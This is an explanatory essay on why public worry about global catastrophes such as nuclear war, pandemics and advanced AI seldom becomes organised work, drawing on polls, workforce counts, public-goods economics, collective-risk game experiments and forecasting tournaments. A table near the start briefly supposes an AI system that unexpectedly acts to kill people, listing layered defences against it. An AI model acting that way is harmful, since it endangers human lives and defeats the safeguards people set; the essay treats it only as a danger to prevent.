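# Why concern about global catastrophic risks does not become organised action

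## How large is the gap between concern about global catastrophe and work against it?

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms human well-being across the world. The term has no sharp boundary. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, is near the lower limit, while a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid impact would clearly qualify. An existential risk is the narrower chance of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most global catastrophes would not be existential, because survivors would be able to rebuild.

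Many people worry about global catastrophic risks, but few work against them in an organised way. Organised action means work that people do together over years, with staff, money and some power to change what governments, companies or laboratories do. A signature or a single donation may support such work but does not count as organised action. People who study why this work fails to grow look for a bottleneck, the resource or step whose shortage limits the total result, so that adding more of anything else changes little. Much of the recent evidence on careers and funding comes from AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. That field is young and unusually dependent on private donors, so findings about it may not apply to nuclear or biological security.

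### What the work would consist of

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort the possible work into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response keeps one that has started from growing to global scale, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The table applies their general recommendations to three dangers they use as examples.

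| Danger | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Failsafe warning systems and launch routines | Keeping a first exchange from escalating | Food supplies for a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause |
| Engineered pandemic that terrorists release | Limits on access to dangerous information | Early detection, with contingency plans ready to run | Isolated, self-sufficient shelters |
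| AI system that unexpectedly acts to kill people | Risk-management rules at laboratories, and regular scanning for new hazards | Safeguards at the points where a single step could multiply the damage | Refuges that keep working after infrastructure fails |

The chance of extinction, *p*, is the product of the chances that each layer fails. If *c* is the chance that a danger gets past prevention, *g* the chance that the resulting catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction, then *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. With invented values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02, *p* is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves *p*, but equal absolute cuts have very different effects. Lowering *c* from 0.10 to 0.09 reduces *p* by a tenth, while lowering *e* from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces it by half.

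Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which factor they can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and almost impossible to lower, so money should go to detection and deflection, and to food security after an impact. Where every layer has a fair chance of stopping the danger, the cheap improvements in each soon run out, so a large budget is best spread across all three, though a small one may do more good in a single layer.

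So the work requires arms-control negotiators, virologists, engineers and agricultural planners, who work in different professions and seldom share an employer. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 review of where people might best survive, finds that no place on Earth is resilient against every kind of global catastrophe. Australia is resilient in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation. Governments may also fail to implement even a sound policy when each has an incentive to let others bear the cost. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their classification does not help with implementation.

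### How much people worry, and how little they prioritise it

Many Americans tell pollsters that they worry about global catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73 per cent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Two weeks earlier, Politico had asked 2,064 US adults about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent answered that it almost certainly will, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Nuclear war worries people on a similar scale. In a YouGov survey reported in Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025), 46 per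 cent of Americans thought a nuclear war involving the United States was likely within ten years.

Some of this concern rises and falls with the news, so an institution that needs ten years of steady support cannot count on it. In January 2022, 43 per cent of Britons named nuclear war among the likeliest causes of human extinction; after Russia invaded Ukraine, YouGov found 61 per cent, with hardly any change for other causes. In March 2022, 71 per cent of Americans thought the war had made the use of nuclear weapons somewhere in the world more likely. By February 2026 the share had fallen to 49 per cent, according to AP-NORC (2026). Worry about disease faded faster. The share of US adults who called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat fell from 76 per cent in March 2020 to 57 per cent two years later, in Pew figures reported by TechNewsLit.

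General unease about AI has been steadier. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. The question covers everyday uses, though, so it is a poor measure of fear of catastrophe.

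Survey answers depend heavily on the form of the question. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list. Climate change came up in 58 per cent of answers, nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in 42 per cent, pandemics in 37 per cent, and AI in 9 per cent. Opinion may well have changed since, and Britain is not the United States, but the gap between 9 and 73 per cent suggests that many people who tick "somewhat concerned" about AI had not been thinking about it before they were asked.

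Experts also see reason to act. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts assumed that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce 24 risks, and still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 per cent for all of them. They put it above 10 per cent for several, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) covers six dangers, including AI, nuclear war and supervolcanoes, and concludes that the overall risk has been rising and will probably rise further over the coming decade. Experts disagree widely about the probabilities, but the case for prevention does not depend on the highest estimates. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* finds it unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could plausibly end the species, but holds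 that both are likely and destructive enough to justify strong preventive efforts.

Concern about global catastrophe drops sharply when people have to rank it against other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 per cent placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters held the belief without ranking AI that high. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expect extinction, which is barely more than the 6 per cent among all voters. The percentages are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but on these numbers voters who think AI will probably end humanity are hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a political priority.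 The title's "don't care" is too strong, because someone who puts rent and medical bills first may care about extinction but think they can't do anything about it by voting.

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave a similar picture. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including nuclear war and pandemics. About 6 in 10 voters in the same poll thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). That quarter is larger than The Argument's 6 per cent partly because voters could call any number of factors crucial but could choose only two top issues in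 The Argument's poll. It also includes people who fear for their jobs rather than fearing a catastrophe.

People are much more likely to support a policy than to treat it as a priority. In the September survey by Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a wish to slow AI down, alongside a belief that the country must develop it faster than China. Respondents can agree with a proposal on the telephone without giving anything up, and politicians risk little by ignoring a view that decides few votes.

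### How many people do the work

The most detailed count of people working on AI safety dates from September 2025. Its compiler searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated their staff in full-time equivalents. The estimates were about 620 at 68 active technical organisations and about 490 at 45 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy. The total was about 1,100, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. If that growth continued, the total would be about 1,400 in 2026.

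A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety, thinks that figure is too low because the 2025 count leaves out many safety staff at AI companies, and academics who do relevant research without belonging to anything with "AI safety" in its name. The count also has other errors, some too low and some too high. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but someone who works there puts the number at 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, though one staff member guesses that only a quarter of that work concerns the risks of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

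Even if the true number of people working on AI safety were five times the estimate, it would be only 7,000 worldwide, while tens of millions of voters in the United States alone think extinction from AI is likely. This ratio proves little, because nobody expects every worried voter to change jobs. The number of workers the problem requires matters more, but there is little evidence about it. One guess, by analogy with earlier problems, is that it requires at least a few thousand. If that guess is right and the estimate is a large undercount, AI safety may already have enough people, and the shortfall would be in what they work on or how much power they have to change anything.

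No comparable count appears to exist for nuclear war or pandemics, partly because it is hard to decide whom to include. Weapons inspectors, diplomats, early-warning officers and public-health laboratories all do things that lower these risks, usually as one duty among many and under some other name. Depending on the definition, a count might come to a few hundred people or to a very large number. The organisation behind the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a budget of about 1.4 million dollars a year as of 2020, but that figure does not represent the whole field, because national health and defence agencies with far larger budgets work on the same danger. AI, nuclear and biological risk cannot be reliably ranked by the number of people working on each, because the estimate for AI is disputed and the other two have none.

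### From belief to organised work

Five things have to go right before a worried person becomes part of organised action:

1. The person believes that the danger is real.
2. The person is willing to act on that belief at some cost in money, time or career.
3. The person finds a role in which their skills are of use.
4. Someone pays for the role.
5. The role belongs to an organisation with the authority to change something, such as a ministry that can write a rule or a company that can delay a product.

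A failure at any link has the same visible result, many worried people and little organised work, so the competing explanations are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a million people believe in a danger. One in a hundred is willing to act, which leaves 10,000, and one in ten of those finds a useful role, which leaves 1,000. Half of them get paid, and half of that group work somewhere with authority, which leaves 250. If instead one believer in ten were willing to act but only one in a hundred of those found a role, the result would still be 250. An observer who knows only the first and last figures cannot tell whether the main obstacle is unwillingness to act or a shortage of roles.

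The remedy depends on whether the limit is willingness or the number of roles. If willingness is scarce and roles can grow to match the supply of people, a campaign that doubles willingness doubles the number of people doing the work. If the number of roles is fixed at 1,000, which is a bottleneck in the strict sense, the same campaign produces 100,000 more applicants but no more workers.

The chain is a simplification. Volunteers and voters can pressure a government without being paid, so they skip the fourth link. The links also affect one another. A student who sees no jobs in pandemic preparedness may train for something else, and a later survey would then record the student as unwilling to do the work, even though the original cause was a lack of jobs. Telling the explanations apart therefore takes evidence from the middle of the chain, such as qualified applicants whom employers turn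 away, posts that stay vacant, money that donors cannot place, or staff whose findings nobody has a duty to act on.

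## Why do people and states who agree on a danger leave the work to others?

A government that wants a danger reduced may still be better off if another government pays to reduce it. Economists explain this by treating a lower risk of catastrophe as a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. A country that stops a pandemic at its source also protects its neighbours, but it cannot charge them for that protection.

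The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will usually not act on a shared interest unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward that only contributors receive, such as a salary or professional standing. Small groups do better because one member may gain enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He pointed out that most of the people who would benefit from preventing it are not yet born. They cannot pay or bargain, so even a generation whose members cooperated perfectly might spend too little on prevention.

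### Who pays and who benefits

In an invented example, a worldwide network to detect new pathogens costs 10 billion dollars and lowers the world's expected losses by 100 billion. Twenty-five countries share the benefit equally, so each receives 4 billion. A country that paid for the whole network would lose 6 billion, even though the world would gain 90 billion. If all twenty-five split the bill equally, each would pay 0.4 billion and gain 3.6 billion overall.

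Even when countries split the cost, each still has an incentive to leave it to the others. Suppose the benefit shrinks in proportion to the network. A country that withholds its 0.4 billion deprives the world of 4 billion in protection, but bears only 0.16 billion of that loss itself, so it is 0.24 billion better off. The other twenty-four countries have the same incentive to free-ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

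More generally, a country that receives a share *s* of the benefit gains from paying alone only if the worldwide benefit is more than 1/*s* times the cost. Here *s* is 4 per cent, so the network would have to return more than 25 times its cost, and it returns ten times. One person's share is about one in eight billion, so someone who gives 1,000 dollars to the network buys 10,000 dollars of protection for the world and personally receives about a ten-thousandth of a cent. People who give money or time to such work must therefore have another reason, such as conscience or a wage.

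### Lack of trust and lack of a first contributor

Parties that would gladly pay their share if the others paid theirs may also hold back because they doubt that the others will. This is the assurance problem. Suppose the same network is useless unless all twenty-five countries join. A country that expects the other twenty-four to pay should now pay too, because its 0.4 billion brings it a benefit of 4 billion. It should pay whenever it thinks the chance that all the others will join is above one in ten. But if each of the others is 90 per cent reliable, independently of the rest, the chance that all twenty-four pay is only 8 per cent. Each country then keeps its money, although all of them want the network and none is trying to cheat.

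According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, it would be in the interest of a large emitter such as China or the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions if warming beyond some point would be catastrophic and it were confident that enough others would cut theirs. Where distrust is the obstacle, promises and visible first steps may be enough to bring about cooperation. A free-rider has no reason to act just because others will, so overcoming free-riding requires a penalty or a reward.

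Work may also fail to start because the first contributions achieve little. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver studied this in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). When early contributions do the most good, some people contribute and the rest rely on them, but when later contributions do the most good, nobody wants to go first. Suppose the first 5 billion dollars spent on the network prevents 10 billion of losses and the next 5 billion prevents 90 billion. A country that receives a tenth of the benefit gets back 20 cents on each early dollar and 1.80 dollars on each later one. It would be willing to pay towards the second half, but only after someone else had paid for the first. Marwell and Oliver therefore emphasise the role of a small core of unusually interested and well-resourced people who carry the work through its unrewarding early stage.

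### How separate efforts combine

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, distinguishes three kinds of global public good by how countries' efforts combine.

Some public goods depend on the total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a country gains as much from a cut made elsewhere as from its own, and is constantly tempted to leave the cuts to others. Other public goods depend on the weakest contributor. Smallpox could not be eradicated while it still circulated in a single country, so countries that had eliminated it had a strong reason to help the last ones finish. Safety in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens is similar, because one careless laboratory can start an outbreak however careful the others are.

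A third group of goods depends on the single best effort. If an asteroid is on course for Earth, one successful deflection protects everyone, and a second mission is useful only in case the first fails. Other countries can free-ride without doing harm as long as one country is able and willing to deflect the asteroid.

Most programmes against catastrophe mix the three. One good laboratory can design a vaccine against a new virus, but containing the virus before the vaccine arrives depends on surveillance in the countries least able to afford it. The free-riding account therefore applies fully to some parts of the work and hardly at all to others. Asteroid defence and vaccine design should not require a worldwide agreement.

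### Experiments in which paying was the better choice

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested with real money whether groups would pay to avoid a shared loss. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed €120 by the end, or €20 a head. If the group reached the target, its players kept whatever they had not paid in. The fund then went towards climate protection, as a newspaper advertisement, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* explains. If the group fell short, its players had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all their remaining money. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

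If everyone pays €2 in every round, each player goes home with €20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each has €40 and keeps it only if the loss does not happen.

| Chance of losing the money if the target is missed | Each player's payoff if all pay €20 | Expected payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
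| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, players could expect more money by keeping what they had and taking the risk. At 50 per cent the two choices were equal on average, and a cautious player should prefer the certain €20, yet only one group reached the target. The failure of half the groups at 90 per cent is more surprising, because a player whose five partners had paid €100 between them gained nothing by free-riding. That player could pay the last €20 and keep €20, or pay nothing and expect €4.

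Distrust explains much of this. If the other five players will pay less than €80 in total, even a player who gives everything cannot save the group, so someone who expects that should pay nothing. Free-riding explains some of it too. When a group is €4 short in the last round, any one player would rather fill the gap than lose nearly everything, but would prefer that someone else did. The failed groups tended to go wrong in the final rounds, when waiting for others is most dangerous.

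Ten groups is a small sample, and five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent. The number of groups that succeeded fell from five to one to none as the risk went down, which is more informative because it shows that the players responded to the incentives.

Communication seems to help. In the game experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players did better against a collective risk when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Messages helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind but made no difference to players determined to free-ride, as we would expect if distrust and free-riding are separate problems.

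### Uncertainty about the damage and about the threshold

The players in Milinski's game knew exactly how much their group had to contribute, which governments seldom know. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested two kinds of uncertainty separately, with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten members. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

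When students knew the threshold was 150, one who bought a fair share of 15 chips took home €32.50 if the other nine did the same. One who bought none while the other nine bought 15 each took home €22.75, because the group missed its target. A student therefore did best by buying a fair share if the others did too.

Eight of ten groups avoided the loss in this version. Barrett and Dannenberg then made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, and all ten groups avoided it. When they instead made the threshold uncertain, anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Groups bought an average of 77 chips, and nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss. Groups that faced both kinds of uncertainty did about as badly. Across the 20 games with an uncertain threshold, the loss was certain in 16 and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four, and all 20 groups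 suffered it.

The cause is that an uncertain threshold makes one more chip worth less to its buyer than it costs. When the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, that chip saves its buyer €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each further chip within that range raises the group's chance of safety by only one percentage point. That chip costs €1 and is worth €2 to the ten members together, but its buyer gets only 20 cents of that, 15 from the added safety and the ordinary 5. So an uncertain threshold turns an assurance problem back into a free-riding problem, even though the danger is no smaller and everyone knows it exists.

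By the same arithmetic, if the range is *R* chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the price of €1 only if *R* is below about 15.8, so cooperation should break down when the range is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With a range of 10 chips, from 145 to 155, four groups in ten bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20 or 30 chips, no group avoided it. The share of students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged fell from 98 per cent with a known threshold to 80 per cent with a range of 10 and 18 per cent with a range of 100.

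If uncertainty about the threshold is the obstacle, better science might remove it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 groups of six play a ten-round game much like Milinski's, but with a chance to make proposals and pledges. Ten groups played each of four versions. When the target was known to be $120, nine groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three collected $120, the average target. In the third version, groups began with that wide range and learned halfway through that the target lay between $108 and $132. Seven of them collected $120, but only two reached the $132 that guaranteed meeting the target. In the fourth, a vaguer warning of a target between $84 and $156 had little effect. With so few groups, the difference between three successes and seven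 could be chance, but the rise in payments after the precise warning was too large to be put down to chance.

These games resemble climate change more than they do nuclear war or engineered pandemics. No known amount of diplomacy brings the chance of a nuclear exchange to zero, and each improvement in a warning system lowers the chance a little further. By the logic of the chip game, this is close to the worst case for cooperation, because no single contribution is ever decisive. In the laboratory, uncertainty about the damage was not what prevented cooperation, so more research into how terrible a nuclear war or a pandemic would be may do little for cooperation among governments that already accept the danger.

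### Leaving something for the next generation

People in all these games paid to protect themselves. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues built a game in which restraint helps only those who come later. Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance that another follows. Players who take less always earn less, because later players cannot pay them back.

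Most people were restrained anyway, with 68 per cent taking no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the minority who took more were enough to make the pools collapse. Of 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four had a full pool to hand over, and no full pool reached the fourth generation. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. If 68 per cent of people are restrained, a random group of five has about a 15 per cent chance (0.68⁵) of containing only restrained people.

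Hauser and colleagues then let each generation vote. Every player proposed an amount, and everyone took the median, the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation. This is partly because three restrained players could now overrule two greedy ones. With 68 per cent restrained, a random group of five has such a majority about 81 per cent of the time. The vote also raised the restrained share to 88 per cent, which lifts that chance to about 99 per cent. People who had feared that others would waste their sacrifice no longer had to worry about it.

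Voting failed when it bound only some players. In another version of the game, three players followed their own median vote and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted fifteen generations with this partial vote, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. Uncertainty about the limit did less harm. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) told some players only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units, and found that voting still preserved the pool.

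A national parliament can bind its taxpayers in this way, which is a familiar solution to free-riding among citizens. Countries have no comparable vote, and each can stay out of a treaty, like the two players whom the vote did not bind. Hauser and colleagues compare this situation to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Their result also depends on a majority that wants to protect the future and faces that choice directly. In an election, voters weigh nuclear war or a pandemic against wages and rents, and polls show that few put catastrophe first.

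### Whether a greater danger makes people less willing to prevent it

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the incentive to reduce a danger can weaken as the danger grows. Their argument depends on the discount factor, the weight that someone gives today to a benefit one year from now. A factor of 1 means that next year counts as much as this year, and a lower factor means more impatience.

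The argument runs as follows:

1. Let *m* be a person's chance of dying in a given year and *M* the chance that humanity goes extinct in that year. Someone who cares only about their own life enjoys next year's benefit only if they escape both, so their discount factor is (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*).
2. Someone who cares equally about their descendants also counts the benefit that those descendants enjoy. If *b* is the birth rate, the factor becomes (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*). When births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and the factor is 1 − *M*.
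3. Having children therefore offsets one's own death but does nothing to offset extinction, which takes the descendants too.
4. When people come to believe that *M* is higher, they give less weight to the future, whether they are selfish or care about their descendants.
5. Preventing extinction costs money now and pays off later, so people who give less weight to the future are less willing to pay for it.

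Suppose a project pays back 100 after 50 years. A dynasty of constant size values it today at 95 if the extinction risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and at about 61 if the risk is 1 per cent a year. If the project costs 80, it is worth doing only at the lower risk.

The first four steps follow from the mathematics, given some strong assumptions. Growiec and Prettner hold both risks constant over time and leave out every other reason for impatience. They argue for the fifth step in words but do not model it. That step is also the weakest, because a project that prevents extinction, unlike an ordinary investment, changes *M*.

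The assumption of a constant risk matters a great deal. If each year of human life has the same value, the expected future is worth 1/*M* years, which is 1,000 years at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and 100 years at 1 per cent. Halving the risk for ever doubles that figure, so it gains 1,000 years in the safer world and only 100 in the more dangerous one, as in the paradox. Halving the risk for a single year gains half a year in both. But if the danger is concentrated in the coming year and the risk is 0.1 per cent a year after that, halving this year's risk gains more when the risk is higher: half a year if it is 0.1 per cent and five years if it is 1 per cent. People who think that the next few decades are unusually dangerous should therefore be willing to pay more as their estimate of the danger rises.

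Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. This covers most proposed prevention, since hardly anyone proposes to spend money on measures they expect to fail. Extinction risk also lowers the value of future benefits much less than ordinary impatience does. Economists who model whole economies typically use a discount rate of about 5 per cent a year, which makes 100 in 50 years worth about 8.7 today, before accounting for extinction risk. Raising that risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year lowers the value from about 8.3 to 5.3. The mechanism may discourage some people from long investments such as pensions, but it does little to explain why governments neglect prevention.

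### Would a large country gain enough to act alone?

Free-riding should lead countries to spend less than the world as a whole would want, but not to spend almost nothing, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis governments apply to road safety or pollution already justifies far more spending on catastrophic risk, even when a government counts only the benefits to its own living citizens.

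Their method rests on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay 100 dollars to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. In a country of 340 million people, a one-in-10,000 reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would save 34,000 expected lives, worth 340 billion dollars. If a programme can achieve that reduction for less, the country gains from paying the whole bill, whatever other countries do and whatever value it places on future generations.

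This is Olson's case of a member who gains enough to justify paying the whole cost alone. In the detection network example, a country with 4 per cent of the benefit should act alone once the worldwide benefit exceeds 25 times the cost. Some existing work is so cheap that this calculation is hardly needed. Any large state could easily pay the whole budget of the Biological Weapons Convention by itself.

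The weak point is the estimate of how far the money would lower the risk. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars reduces the chance of nuclear war, and a hundredfold error would reverse the conclusion for many programmes. The prices people put on small everyday risks also may not apply to the death of a whole population. Still, the argument does not need every programme to pass. If even the cheapest and best-understood measures go unfunded in a country that would gain from them on its own, the reason must lie partly inside that country. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government should do by its own rules, but none of the officials and voters who make up a government receives the 340 billion.

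### Conflict over who pays within a country

Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger raise a different objection in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They reviewed the evidence on climate politics, the standard example of free-riding among states, and found little support for the claim that free-riding drives it. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and of whether a treaty was in place to deal with free-riders. For example, the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

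On their account, the main conflict is inside each country, between those who would lose from a policy and those who would gain. Coal companies and their workers know they would lose a great deal, while wind turbine makers would gain. Policy changes when the balance of power between these groups changes. A government that does nothing may therefore be giving way to its own coal industry, even if it gives China as its reason.

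The evidence is stronger against some versions of the free-riding account than others. If governments acted only when they trusted others to act, a large defection should make the rest give up, and the history of Kyoto counts against that. But in the simplest free-riding model, such as the network whose benefits grow in proportion to its funding, a country's best choice does not depend on what the others do, so that model is also consistent with governments ignoring one another. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that free-riding and domestic conflict often predict the same behaviour, so their review does more to show that free-riding is unproven as the main cause than to show that it is absent.

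If free-riding is the obstacle, countries need a treaty with penalties, such as the trade restrictions that supported the agreement to protect the ozone layer. But if the problem is domestic conflict, the same treaty will not pass at home until someone compensates those it would hurt or outvotes them.

How far this objection applies to risks other than climate change depends on who would lose from action. Tracking asteroids or monitoring sewage for new viruses threatens no large industry, so a fight over costs cannot be the main reason for any shortage of money for such programmes. Limits on nuclear arsenals affect weapons manufacturers and the regions that depend on them. Limits on AI would impose costs on some of the world's most valuable companies, which also compete with one another.

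## Why does a person who accepts the danger so rarely act on it?

Few of the people who tell pollsters that they fear a catastrophe would lose a job or a business if someone prevented it. Free-riding explains part of their inaction. Yet millions of people vote and give to charity for almost no personal return, so there must be other reasons. Researchers and essayists have proposed four:

1. The person's belief in the danger is weaker than it sounds.
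2. The person believes in the danger but does not feel how large the loss would be.
3. Other people seem calm, so the person doubts the danger or feels foolish reacting to it.
4. The person sees nothing useful to do.

Better evidence might strengthen a weak belief, but it does little for someone who is already convinced but does not know where to start.

### How firm the belief is

Public estimates of extinction risk can change a millionfold with the form of the question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, included a survey of the general public. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5 per cent that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, gave a median of one in 30 million. Many respondents probably had no settled estimate before the survey.

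Answers can also conflict within a single survey. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63 per cent agreed. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve that rank, and 71 per cent gave a figure higher than their own estimate of the risk. At least 34 per cent must therefore have called extinction the top priority while also implying that it was too unlikely to be one.

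Experts have usually thought about their forecasts for longer, and the tournament tested whether argument could change those forecasts. Its 169 participants were either experts on dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and then debated in mixed groups. They could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

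According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert at the end gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

Four months of debate changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no event will soon prove a forecast wrong. Some participants instead blamed the format, complaining in comments under the announcement that they had to debate in writing with a dozen mostly anonymous team-mates and wait more than a week for replies. About half the experts dropped out,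 compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have held unusually strong views.

A second project, in 2023, removed some of these obstacles. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. The worried participants were recruited through the project's funder and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence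 and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, so they may not represent AI experts in general.

The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30 per cent and the worried group at 40 per cent. But the worried group expected that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this to happen in about 2450. Someone who expects the danger to arrive in four centuries has little reason to change jobs now.

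Opponents do sometimes change each other's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had done joint research with a scientific opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Those scholars had new data, while the forecasters mostly had one another's arguments.

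Later events have not settled the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's questions to resolve. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters saw about as much long-term risk as the others. Both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

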